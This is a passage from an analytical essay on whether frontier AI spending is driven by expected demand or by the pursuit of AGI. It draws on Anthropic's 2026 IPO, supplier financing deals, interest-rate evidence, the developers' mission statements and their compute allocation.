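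Cabot Wealth also cites Anthropic's figure of $40 trillion for the value of knowledge work in 2025. That is about a third of world output, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at $118 trillion. Companies preparing to sell shares often publish a "total addressable market", an estimate of everything they could conceivably sell. As Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* explains, most of these estimates count existing spending, while Anthropic counted the value of all the work its models might help with or perform. The figure isn't a sales forecast, and in the prospectus Anthropic describes its near-term opportunity as making workers more productive. A company might choose a number like this to describe AGI to investors in market terms, or to make its current sales look like a small beginning.

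### The November share sale

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, the most any company has ever raised in one. It sold the shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range at which it had marketed them, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The price closed at about $97 on the first day. At that price, the company was worth $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

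Business partners bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Together, the two sales raised about $107 billion, equal to roughly a year and a half of computing commitments at next year's rate. But some of the money went to existing shareholders who were selling.

The investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that, to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and would have to keep 40 to 50 per cent of it after the cost of serving customers. An ordinary company can reach sales close to the upper figure. The chipmaker Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion comes to about $463 billion a year, although Nvidia got there by selling chips to the AI industry. A value of $1.8 trillion requires either nearly twice as much revenue or better margins, and the margins in Anthropic's prospectus were well above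 PitchBook's assumption.

However, a share price doesn't show which future the buyers expected. Suppose investors think there is a 95 per cent chance that Anthropic becomes a large software company worth $840 billion and a 5 per cent chance that it builds AGI first and is worth $20 trillion. The expected value is about $1.8 trillion, and more than half of it comes from the AGI outcome. Investors who give AGI no chance but expect faster sales growth could arrive at the same price.

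The sale did show that investors would fund a developer whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an appeal in September for the whole industry to slow down. Investors may have doubted that a slowdown would happen, or thought that a slower Anthropic would still be profitable. Either way, they will have little say, because the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and a separate trust chooses most of the board. Public shareholders can put pressure on the company mainly by selling their shares or refusing to buy more, which matters a great deal because the company has to pay for so much computing.

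### When suppliers fund their own customers

Some AI investment returns to the investor as sales. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of the developer, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If customers eventually pay the developer enough, the arrangement works like a carmaker lending buyers the money for a car. If they don't, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its best customer.

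The buyers in Anthropic's private sale of shares included Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Broadcom, all of which supply it with chips or computing. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

A second article, UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), explains one of the Broadcom deals. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a new company, which will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company sells the equipment, and Broadcom makes up any difference between the sale price and 72.5 per cent of the debt. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding, Broadcom would guarantee $29 billion, so if the equipment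 sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom would pay at most about $43 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, points out that guarantees like this may protect each lender while concentrating risk in the financial system.

Circular deals make demand harder to measure, since some chip orders exist only because the seller supplied the money. They also give suppliers their own reason to keep the race going. Broadcom can gain from financing Anthropic whether or not it believes in AGI, and Google finances a direct competitor to its own models partly because that competitor rents its computers and buys its chips.

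The terms of one deal are unusually good evidence of what financiers worry about. Anthropic can cover some lease payments by giving Broadcom notes that convert into shares. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, but if Anthropic misses the agreement's revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom can convert the notes at a discount to the market price. Broadcom negotiated protection against disappointing sales, whereas a financier that cared mainly about the payoff from AGI would more likely have asked for terms tied to technical progress or to a share of that payoff.

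### Money for companies with nothing to sell

A few companies have raised billions of dollars without a product, which is the closest the industry comes to a test of whether investors would fund AI without current demand. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Investors gave it $1 billion that year and another $2 billion in 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. In early 2026, investors reportedly put about $1 billion each into two more research companies, Ineffable Intelligence (founded by David Silver, formerly a DeepMind researcher) and AMI Labs (founded by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist).

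The hope of a breakthrough can evidently attract money to a company without customers, but the amounts are small by the industry's standards. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion is less than half of one per cent of what the cloud companies will spend in 2026. Its investors could also profit without superintelligence if a larger company bought the start-up for its researchers. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and, when that failed, hired its chief executive.

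When Anthropic was small, the case it made to investors was closer to the AGI prize. In 2023, TechCrunch obtained a pitch in which the company planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic predicted that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Investors who believed this were paying for a prize, by the rough test of whether the payoff depends on arriving first. The prediction about catching up looks wrong so far, since even open models seem to be only months behind in 2026.

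OpenAI went further and warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Taken literally, the warning suggests that OpenAI's backers were not after ordinary profits. At the time, a non-profit controlled the business and investors' profits were capped. Later investors were less willing to accept those terms. When the Japanese group SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in 2025, it reserved the right to halve the total if OpenAI did not restructure, and OpenAI removed the cap that October. Because these later investors insisted on a better claim to the profits, their much larger investments look like an ordinary bet on future earnings.

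### What interest rates imply

Share prices concern a few companies, but AGI would affect the whole economy, so bond prices might reflect expectations of it. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings.

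In a standard simplified model, the real interest rate is r = ρ + δ + γg. Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1 per cent, γ equal to 1, growth of 2 per cent and no extinction risk, the rate is 3 per cent. If people expect growth of 10 per cent, the rate rises to 11 per cent. If growth stays at 2 per cent but the chance of extinction is 5 per cent a year, the rate is 8 per cent.

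Long-term real interest rates in the United States were below 2 per cent when the three economists wrote, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades. They supported the theory with data from many countries, which showed higher long-term real rates where people expected faster growth.

Real interest rates are an imperfect guide to whether investors expect AGI. Bond traders may not have thought about AGI, or may be unable to profit from a view that takes twenty years to prove correct. Real rates can also move for unrelated reasons, such as government borrowing. Heavy borrowing for data centres could push rates up too, so an increase during the building boom would not prove that investors had started to expect AGI.

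In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to reduce this problem by studying the days around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had convinced traders that AGI was closer, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, the fall means that traders lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, whether extinction or enormous abundance, had become less likely. There were few major releases in those two years, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size. The study ends before the largest investments of 2025 and 2026.

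Low interest rates are compatible with enormous AI budgets if investors expect very large ordinary sales. The $6 trillion that would justify the cloud companies' spending is about 5 per cent of current world output, and much of it would replace existing spending on wages. The world economy could absorb that over seven years without the explosive growth that AGI optimists predict. The bond evidence therefore fits the view that most investors are anticipating demand better than the view that they are betting on AGI. The people who run frontier developers may believe something different.

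### A bubble, a race for the market, or fear of building too little

Sceptics think the spending is a bubble, in which investors buy because prices are rising and expect to sell before they fall. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who claims that AI has brought no financial gain to American companies outside the technology sector. According to Fortune, the computing company Oracle has signed data-centre leases of 15 to 19 years, while its customers often sign for five. If those customers leave after five years, Oracle will still owe rent for another decade or more.

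Investors have become more cautious. By the time Anthropic sold its shares, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, had fallen about 13 per cent from its October peak. This caution doesn't prove there was a bubble, since the same investors paid more than Anthropic had first asked. If investors withdrew, the developers that depend on them most would slow first. OpenAI, whose customers cover less than half its costs, would probably have to cut back sooner than Anthropic, though binding contracts would delay the cuts at both.

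An opinion article in Mint offers a different explanation for overspending. It argues that AI is mostly a winner-take-all contest in which perhaps two or three firms will survive, so more companies are building than the market can support. Each company can be making a reasonable bet even though most will lose. If ten firms each spend $100 billion for an equal chance at a market worth $2 trillion, each has an expected gain of $100 billion, but eight or more of them may lose their entire investment. The firms would be racing, but the prize could be an ordinary market, like the one for search engines, rather than AGI. Customers can easily switch between Claude and ChatGPT, which is a reason to doubt that the market will reward a temporary lead so generously.

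Executives argue that building too little is riskier than building too much. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", because Google could use surplus data centres for its other businesses. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta conceded in a podcast in September 2025 that the company might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought moving too slowly was riskier. If superintelligence arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, it would be out of position on what he considered the most important technology. Pichai's argument applies to any product that needs computing, while Zuckerberg's depends on the prospect of something close to AGI.

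Both were defending large bills to shareholders, so they had an interest in making caution sound dangerous. Their argument still holds if the costs are as lopsided as they say. Suppose Google is considering spending an extra $100 billion on data centres. If it turns out not to need them, it recovers half the money and loses $50 billion. If it needs them and hasn't built them, it loses $300 billion of business to competitors. Building is then the better choice if the chance of needing them is above one in seven, so a company could spend the money while believing it probably wouldn't need the data centres. But Google would lose most of the $300 billion only if a competitor had the capacity it lacked. If every company built less, customers would mostly have to wait.

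## The stated mission of building AGI

Most investors seem to be paying for future sales, but the people who run frontier developers have often described their aim as building AGI, in some cases years before they had anything to sell. If they are sincere, the AGI prize could be driving the race whatever shareholders expect. But a grand aim also attracts researchers, journalists and money, so a company might announce one without meaning it. To judge its sincerity, it helps to look at whether the aim came before the revenue and what the company gave up for it.

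### What developers say they are building

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems. A year later, Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent, according to Belsunces Gonçalves's *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a critical study of promises about AGI.

OpenAI's description of its goal has changed several times, as Brian Merchant (2024) traces in *AI Generated Business*, a critical report for the AI Now Institute. When it launched as a non-profit in December 2015, OpenAI wrote of "human-level AI" and of research free from the need to make money. Its April 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI described a system that could master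 a field as well as a world expert, and more fields than any one person. By July 2024, it had a five-level scale that ended with AI able to do the work of an entire organisation.

Software that did most paid work slightly better than the people now doing it, without ever matching a leading scientist, would be AGI under the Charter but not under the 2019 description. The Charter's version is also the easiest to sell, since it describes a product that replaces labour.

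Anthropic's prospectus gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This wording doesn't mention AGI, a term Dario Amodei has called imprecise, or explicitly require Anthropic to build more capable models than its rivals. Its founders have argued since the early days that the company must build such models to fulfil its purpose. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that they believe a company can lead on safety only by building advanced models itself, which would make frontier models a means to the stated purpose.

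Meta adopted the goal late, when Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that it wanted to build general intelligence. In mid-2025 the company set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI, and hired Scale's chief executive to lead the new group. Zuckerberg described the aim as "personal superintelligence", which would help individuals pursue their own goals, and contrasted it with plans to automate all valuable work. Although "superintelligence" is a grander term than AGI, this position comes close to rejecting the goal in OpenAI's Charter.

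Several Chinese companies name AGI as their goal too. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that it had no immediate plans to raise outside money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main aim. That month, Alibaba also promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Liang had less reason than Wu to say what his audience wanted to hear, because he was spending his own firm's money, while Wu was explaining very large spending to the investors who would fund it.

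### Whether the aim came before the revenue

The timing test compares when a company began working toward AGI with when it first earned substantial revenue from AI products. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the second date is the first year that revenue exceeded $100 million.

| Developer | Aimed at general AI from | Who paid at first | First substantial AI product revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Private investors, then Google from 2014 | After 2023, as part of Google |
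| OpenAI | 2015 | Donors, then Microsoft from 2019 | 2023 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Private investors | 2024 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | The founder's hedge fund | Not published |
| Meta | 2024 | Its own advertising profits | Not reported separately |

OpenAI adopted the goal of building AGI about eight years before it had substantial revenue, and Anthropic did so about three years before. DeepMind spent more than a decade on research before its models became a mass-market product. Current demand therefore cannot explain why these companies started. Meta is the exception. By the time Zuckerberg adopted the goal, Meta had long run one of the world's most profitable businesses, and two of its rivals were already selling chatbots.

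Anticipated demand is harder to rule out. The best evidence against it at OpenAI is an exchange from spring 2019, recounted by Merchant. When an interviewer asked Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how the company planned to make money, he answered that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue". He said OpenAI had made investors a soft promise to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman insisted that he believed it. A company that expected to sell software would usually have had some idea of what that software would be.

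Altman was speaking to venture capitalists after a decade of very low interest rates. Merchant argues that investors had by then grown used to backing companies with great ambitions and no sound business plan, so admitting that he had no plan hurt Altman less than it would have hurt most chief executives. Still, his answer fits what OpenAI was doing at the time. By the company's own later account, its leaders calculated in early 2017 how much computing AGI might require and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. That account should be read with caution because OpenAI published it in 2024 while Musk was suing the company, but OpenAI had also announced in March 2019 that it would need to invest billions in computing and staff. It based its planned budget on an estimate of what AGI would take, and it had no sales forecast to use instead.

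These companies spent little by today's standards before they had products. OpenAI launched with $1 billion in pledges but, by its own account, received only about $135 million in donations. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round, led by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on AI risk. That would cover two and a half days of Anthropic's computing at the rate it spent in the first half of 2026. So the mission can explain why these companies exist and why they chose to build general models. It does less to explain why their budgets grew a thousandfold after customers arrived, although OpenAI had hoped to spend billions before then.

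### Promises that cost money or control

A statement of purpose is better evidence when an insincere company would lose something by making it. A company loses nothing by telling a newspaper that AGI will benefit everyone. It may lose a great deal by signing away profits or control, but only if the terms take effect. Several of the best-known terms were already unlikely to take effect when the companies agreed to them.

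When OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. Few investments ever return that much, so the cap hardly mattered to anyone who expected an ordinary technology company. It would limit investors' returns only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, as its founders said it might. OpenAI could therefore offer the cap at little cost while it was small. Once its products had made enormous profits conceivable, the cap stood in the way of SoftBank's full investment, and OpenAI gave it up when it became a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit).

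In exchange, the non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company. Suppose, for illustration, that the old terms would have given investors and staff the first $1 trillion OpenAI earned and the non-profit the rest. If OpenAI earned $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the old terms, but a 26 per cent stake would bring it $2.6 trillion. If OpenAI earned only $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old terms and would now receive $260 billion. (These figures leave out a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.) The exchange thus favours the non-profit if OpenAI becomes a large ordinary company and hurts it if AGI brings OpenAI enormous profits. A board that was confident of AGI and free to choose would have been reluctant to accept it, but OpenAI's board was under heavy pressure from investors.

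The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft looked more demanding. Microsoft could use and sell only the systems OpenAI built before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft could therefore have lost access just as the technology became most valuable. Both sides had an interest in how AGI was defined, because OpenAI could free itself by declaring AGI early and Microsoft wanted to make that as hard as possible.

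The reported definition of AGI largely settled the matter in Microsoft's favour. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that AGI would mean a system that could generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, including Microsoft, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI could then declare AGI only once it had a system that could earn enough to pay those investors in full. The definition was also a strange test of intelligence, since Google's search engine has earned more than $100 billion in profit and would pass.

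In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their contract, including the clause that was supposed to keep AGI out of commercial hands. They agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A declaration would still have ended some payments and research rights, but OpenAI could no longer use one to shut out Microsoft, its largest backer.

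Anthropic's arrangements have lasted longer. The trustees who choose most of its board have no financial interest in the company. Their shares pay nothing, and neither does the single special share that gives the founders their voting majority. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic warned in a draft of the prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

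The trust limits the founders less than it appears to. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it would run the company only after enough founders had left. He thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body, but not one designed to protect AI safety. The law doesn't add much pressure either, since only sufficiently large shareholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose.

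The founders' special share is also ambiguous evidence of a mission. Founders of ordinary technology companies, including Meta, have long kept control through shares with extra votes. Giving up income from the special share suggests that the founders want control for reasons other than money, which could be safety or the power and standing that would come from building AGI. All seven have also pledged 80 per cent of their wealth to charity, so each extra dollar of share value is worth about 20 cents to them personally. But they sold more than 23 million shares in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, and even a fifth of that is a large sum for seven people.

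Warnings are easy to include in a prospectus, and Anthropic's has many. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus, but the company also tells investors that it cannot assure them it will achieve that purpose.

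Decisions that required a company to give something up are rarer, and the evidence from them is mixed. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and held it back partly because it feared setting off a race. The delay may have lost the company the consumer market that OpenAI went on to dominate. In February 2026, however, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell short, regardless of what its rivals did. The newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, telling Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". It also notes that the research group GovAI largely accepted this reasoning and found that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard.

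On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A day earlier, about 80 researchers, executives and academics had called Anthropic reckless (The National, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026). It will be unclear which of them is right about the company's priorities until it has to choose between delaying a model and releasing it to waiting customers.

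### AGI as a sales pitch

Merchant argues that talk of AGI took the place of a business model. In his account, OpenAI began partly so that Musk and Altman could check Google's lead in AI. Its story about protecting the world attracted favourable press, talented researchers and patient investors without the company having to explain how it would make money. When ChatGPT unexpectedly succeeded, computing costs forced OpenAI to find revenue quickly. It then sold AGI to employers as the promise of a workforce that could run without people.

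Merchant has good evidence that OpenAI's founders thought about publicity. In November 2015, Musk advised aiming the launch announcement at the general public, because there was "a lot of value" in having people root for the project. He also advised writing a more technical version for recruits. Merchant finds that OpenAI most often spoke of AGI when it needed money or wanted to remind people of the stakes. It published the Charter two months after announcing Musk's departure, put AGI in the headline about Microsoft's 2019 investment, and unveiled its five levels in 2024, when business customers were growing impatient.

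If Merchant is right, a company should talk about AGI most when it needs money and less once it has a proper business. The evidence for the first half of that prediction is weaker than it seems. OpenAI has been raising money, or preparing to, for most of its existence, so almost any announcement would fall near a funding round. Merchant himself notes that OpenAI didn't mention AGI when it announced its largest deal up to that time, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023. He could reply that ChatGPT was then exciting enough to make the AGI story unnecessary. But if a company can be marketing itself well whether or not it mentions AGI, the timing of AGI talk isn't enough to test his theory.

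The second half of the prediction has not come true so far. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $3.4 billion when Merchant wrote, and by the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was about three times that in a single quarter. The company has a business, though it loses money. It still names more general AI as its goal and has made automated AI research a formal target. Merchant also called the long-term case for generative AI as a cost-cutting tool "deeply dubious". Many customers still cannot show that the technology raises their profits, but they have kept buying it.

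Private statements are usually better evidence of belief than public ones. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email suggests that concern about powerful AI was not invented for the press. However, it was also a sales pitch, because Altman was asking a billionaire who worried about AI to help start a laboratory.

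Employees are harder to fool than investors, because they see which projects get computers and staff. If AGI were only a slogan, disillusioned researchers would presumably say so when they left, but the best-known departures have brought complaints that the companies really are pursuing it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to the newsletter The State of AI. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, which makes his statement more costly than most. However, he was describing what the companies do, and a researcher can be right about that without knowing why the board approves it.

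Merchant accepts that many of the people involved believe what they say, but he calls their sincerity immaterial because talk of the risks serves as marketing either way. He is right that a sincere belief can also be useful. The computer scientist John McCarthy admitted that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to raise money for a 1956 summer study, but the researchers who attended did real science.

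Critics accuse Anthropic in particular of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by warning how dangerous they are. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled the charge in June, when the company suggested a conditional global slowdown days after filing privately to sell shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger, and tried to make the company sound as normal as possible. If the warnings were mainly advertising, one would expect them to be most prominent there. Their brief treatment suggests that Anthropic's lawyers and bankers did not think such warnings would help sell shares.

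### A promise that nobody can check

Belsunces Gonçalves goes further than Merchant by treating AGI itself as a fiction that attracts capital. Hype about a product collapses when the product disappoints, but what he calls "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so there is no set point at which it must disappoint. Because nobody agrees what AGI is, when it will come or what it will be worth, investors with different hopes can all back the same project. Founders can also describe AGI as imminent to justify spending now, and as distant to excuse not having delivered it.

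Many of the promises about AGI are hard to check. In September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which would be December 2032 if "a few" means three and 2038 if it means five. Amodei wrote a month later that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so no outcome in 2026 could have proved him wrong. Such a forecast can help a company raise money without putting the forecaster's reputation at risk.

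But Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI as an "ever-receding technological horizon", which implies that forecast dates should slip as they approach. Some have. In April 2024, Musk predicted AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and that deadline passed. DeepMind's founders have been more consistent. In 2011, Legg gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2028, and he repeated that date in a 2023 interview. Hassabis, who has described DeepMind as a twenty-year project since 2010, said in 2025 that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. Both forecasts may be wrong, but neither man has changed his date to suit a funding cycle.

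The theory also implies that money should follow the vision more than the results. At OpenAI and Anthropic, money has mostly followed the results. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI had a vision and no revenue, and $10 billion in 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Both developers raised their largest sums once they had billions in sales, while companies with an AGI vision and no product have raised far less. Belsunces Gonçalves anticipates part of this objection, saying that the visible progress of products such as ChatGPT makes AGI more credible. If so, much of the vision's appeal to investors comes from the products.

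The AI Now Institute (2025) adds that belief in an approaching AGI makes the industry see its development as inevitable, because if one company doesn't build it, another will. The institute compares the present with the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which spent $1 billion on AI in the hope of military advantage and out of fear of Japan, and fell short of its goals. It also cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved a great deal since then, and even a mistaken belief in AGI can drive spending.

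For the same reason, the AGI aim remains a driver even if the marketing critique is right. If every founder were a cynic and AGI talk served only to persuade investors and recruits, the race would still slow if the talk stopped working, because some of the money and staff would go elsewhere. In effect, the critics are arguing that it is investors' and recruits' belief in AGI that matters, rather than the founders'. That was probably truer in 2019, when OpenAI had little else to offer, than in 2026, when most investors can justify their investments by expected sales.

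### How the products changed the organisations

Many of these facts fit a mixed account, in which founders started with a mission, needed products to pay for it, and then found that the products had changed what their organisations could do. OpenAI recognised this risk in 2019. When it announced Microsoft's investment that year, it said the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned to license its technology to Microsoft instead. Amodei left the following year, reportedly over concerns about that partnership.

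ChatGPT began in November 2022 as a free research preview. The launch was so informal that OpenAI's board learned of it on Twitter, according to Helen Toner, then a member. Within months OpenAI was selling subscriptions and corporate contracts, and Microsoft had promised another $10 billion to help meet demand. Unlike a research laboratory, which can cancel a disappointing project, a company with 100 million users and a large computing bill has to keep its service running and improve it before a rival offers something better.

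In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They had money at stake as well as loyalty to Altman, since many were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Although the directors formally owed their first duty to humanity and could dismiss anyone, they could not keep the staff or the computers without him.

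The outcome resembles what two Harvard legal scholars, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, call "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream company. Fortune (2026) summarises it as the risk that people appointed to protect a mission will harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. Fried argues that OpenAI's 2025 conversion did not solve the problem.

DeepMind went through a similar change more slowly. After selling itself to Google, it spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, which Google refused in 2021. When ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023 and assigned the combined lab to build Gemini. Hassabis still talks about AGI, and he now also runs the team behind one of Google's most important products.

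The mixed account predicts that companies will keep the parts of a mission that interfere little with their business and abandon those that come to interfere more. OpenAI's profit cap and the clause that could have excluded Microsoft from AGI fit that pattern, as does Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's trust and founder share have survived, but the founders have not yet had to use them against the company's commercial interests. No developer has abandoned the aim of building more capable general AI, which is also what customers and investors will pay for.

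It is difficult to measure how strongly the mission drives OpenAI today. Without the aim of building AGI, OpenAI would not have existed in 2016. If everyone there stopped believing in AGI tomorrow, the company would still have customers to keep, contracts to honour and rivals selling competing models, so it would probably continue to train larger models. The aim could still matter, because the mission and the market may each be enough on their own to sustain that training. The influence of the founders' beliefs is visible mainly in work that has no customers yet.

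## Research computing and the aim of automating AI research

Frontier developers use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to do a great deal of work that no customer has ordered. How a company divides its chips between the two is better evidence of its priorities than its founding documents. If current demand were driving the race, most additional computing would go to serving customers, but the available figures show more of it going to research.

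### How much computing goes to research

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving compute, so research accounted for nearly three quarters of the total. The estimate relies on documents that investors received in September 2024, so the figures for the last three months are projections. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training and $1 billion on other research, but the $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it. Research's share would be 77 per cent if the cost was spread over three years, and 69 per cent if the $1 billion was the whole cost.

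Epoch AI also left out the computing that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Even if that had cost as much as OpenAI's own serving, research would still have taken 58 per cent of the total.

Anthropic's prospectus has newer figures. Tom's Hardware estimated the split from the accounts, assuming the highest plausible cost for free users and therefore the lowest for research.

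| Developer and period | Serving paying and free users | Training, research and internal use | Share for research and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8bn | $5.0bn | 74% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.14bn | $1.20bn | 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $3.02bn | $5.93bn | 66% |

Anthropic's computing bill rose by $6.6 billion between the two half-years. About 71 per cent of the increase went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. About 21 per cent went to serving paying customers, although revenue had grown fourteenfold. The customer share was this small partly because Claude became much cheaper to run and partly because a shortage of computing left some demand unmet.

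Anthropic told investors that its computing base, most of it bought in advance, "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". Because of that shortage, a chip assigned to research could often have served a customer instead, at least in the short run. Each dollar Anthropic spent on serving paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue on average. At that rate, moving $500 million of computing from research to customers would have raised revenue by about $3.4 billion in six months. The real gain would have been smaller, because cloud partners take fees and the shortage may have been serious only at busy hours. Still, Anthropic seems to have given up substantial sales to keep its research going.

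OpenAI publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the way it splits its computing budget has changed since 2024. Epoch AI reports that the company committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

### Research as product development

The sales that Anthropic gave up are evidence that current demand doesn't set its priorities. They don't show why it valued the research more, and it had an ordinary commercial reason to do so. In a recent quarter, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Applied to the third quarter of 2026, that share comes to about $13.6 billion, more than twice what the company spent on research computing in the first half of the year. Some customers would have kept buying an older model, so the $13.6 billion overstates what the research earned. Even so, a company with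 no interest in AGI could decide to spend just as much on research because of these numbers.

Other industries also spend heavily on research for commercial reasons. Drug makers pay for years of laboratory work before they have anything to sell, and people rarely suggest a motive other than future drug sales. R&D World found that Anthropic's research and development expense in the first half of 2026, $9.74 billion including salaries, exceeded those of the drug makers Merck, Eli Lilly and Pfizer. That was about 60 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which would be extraordinary for an established company but is less so for a young one.

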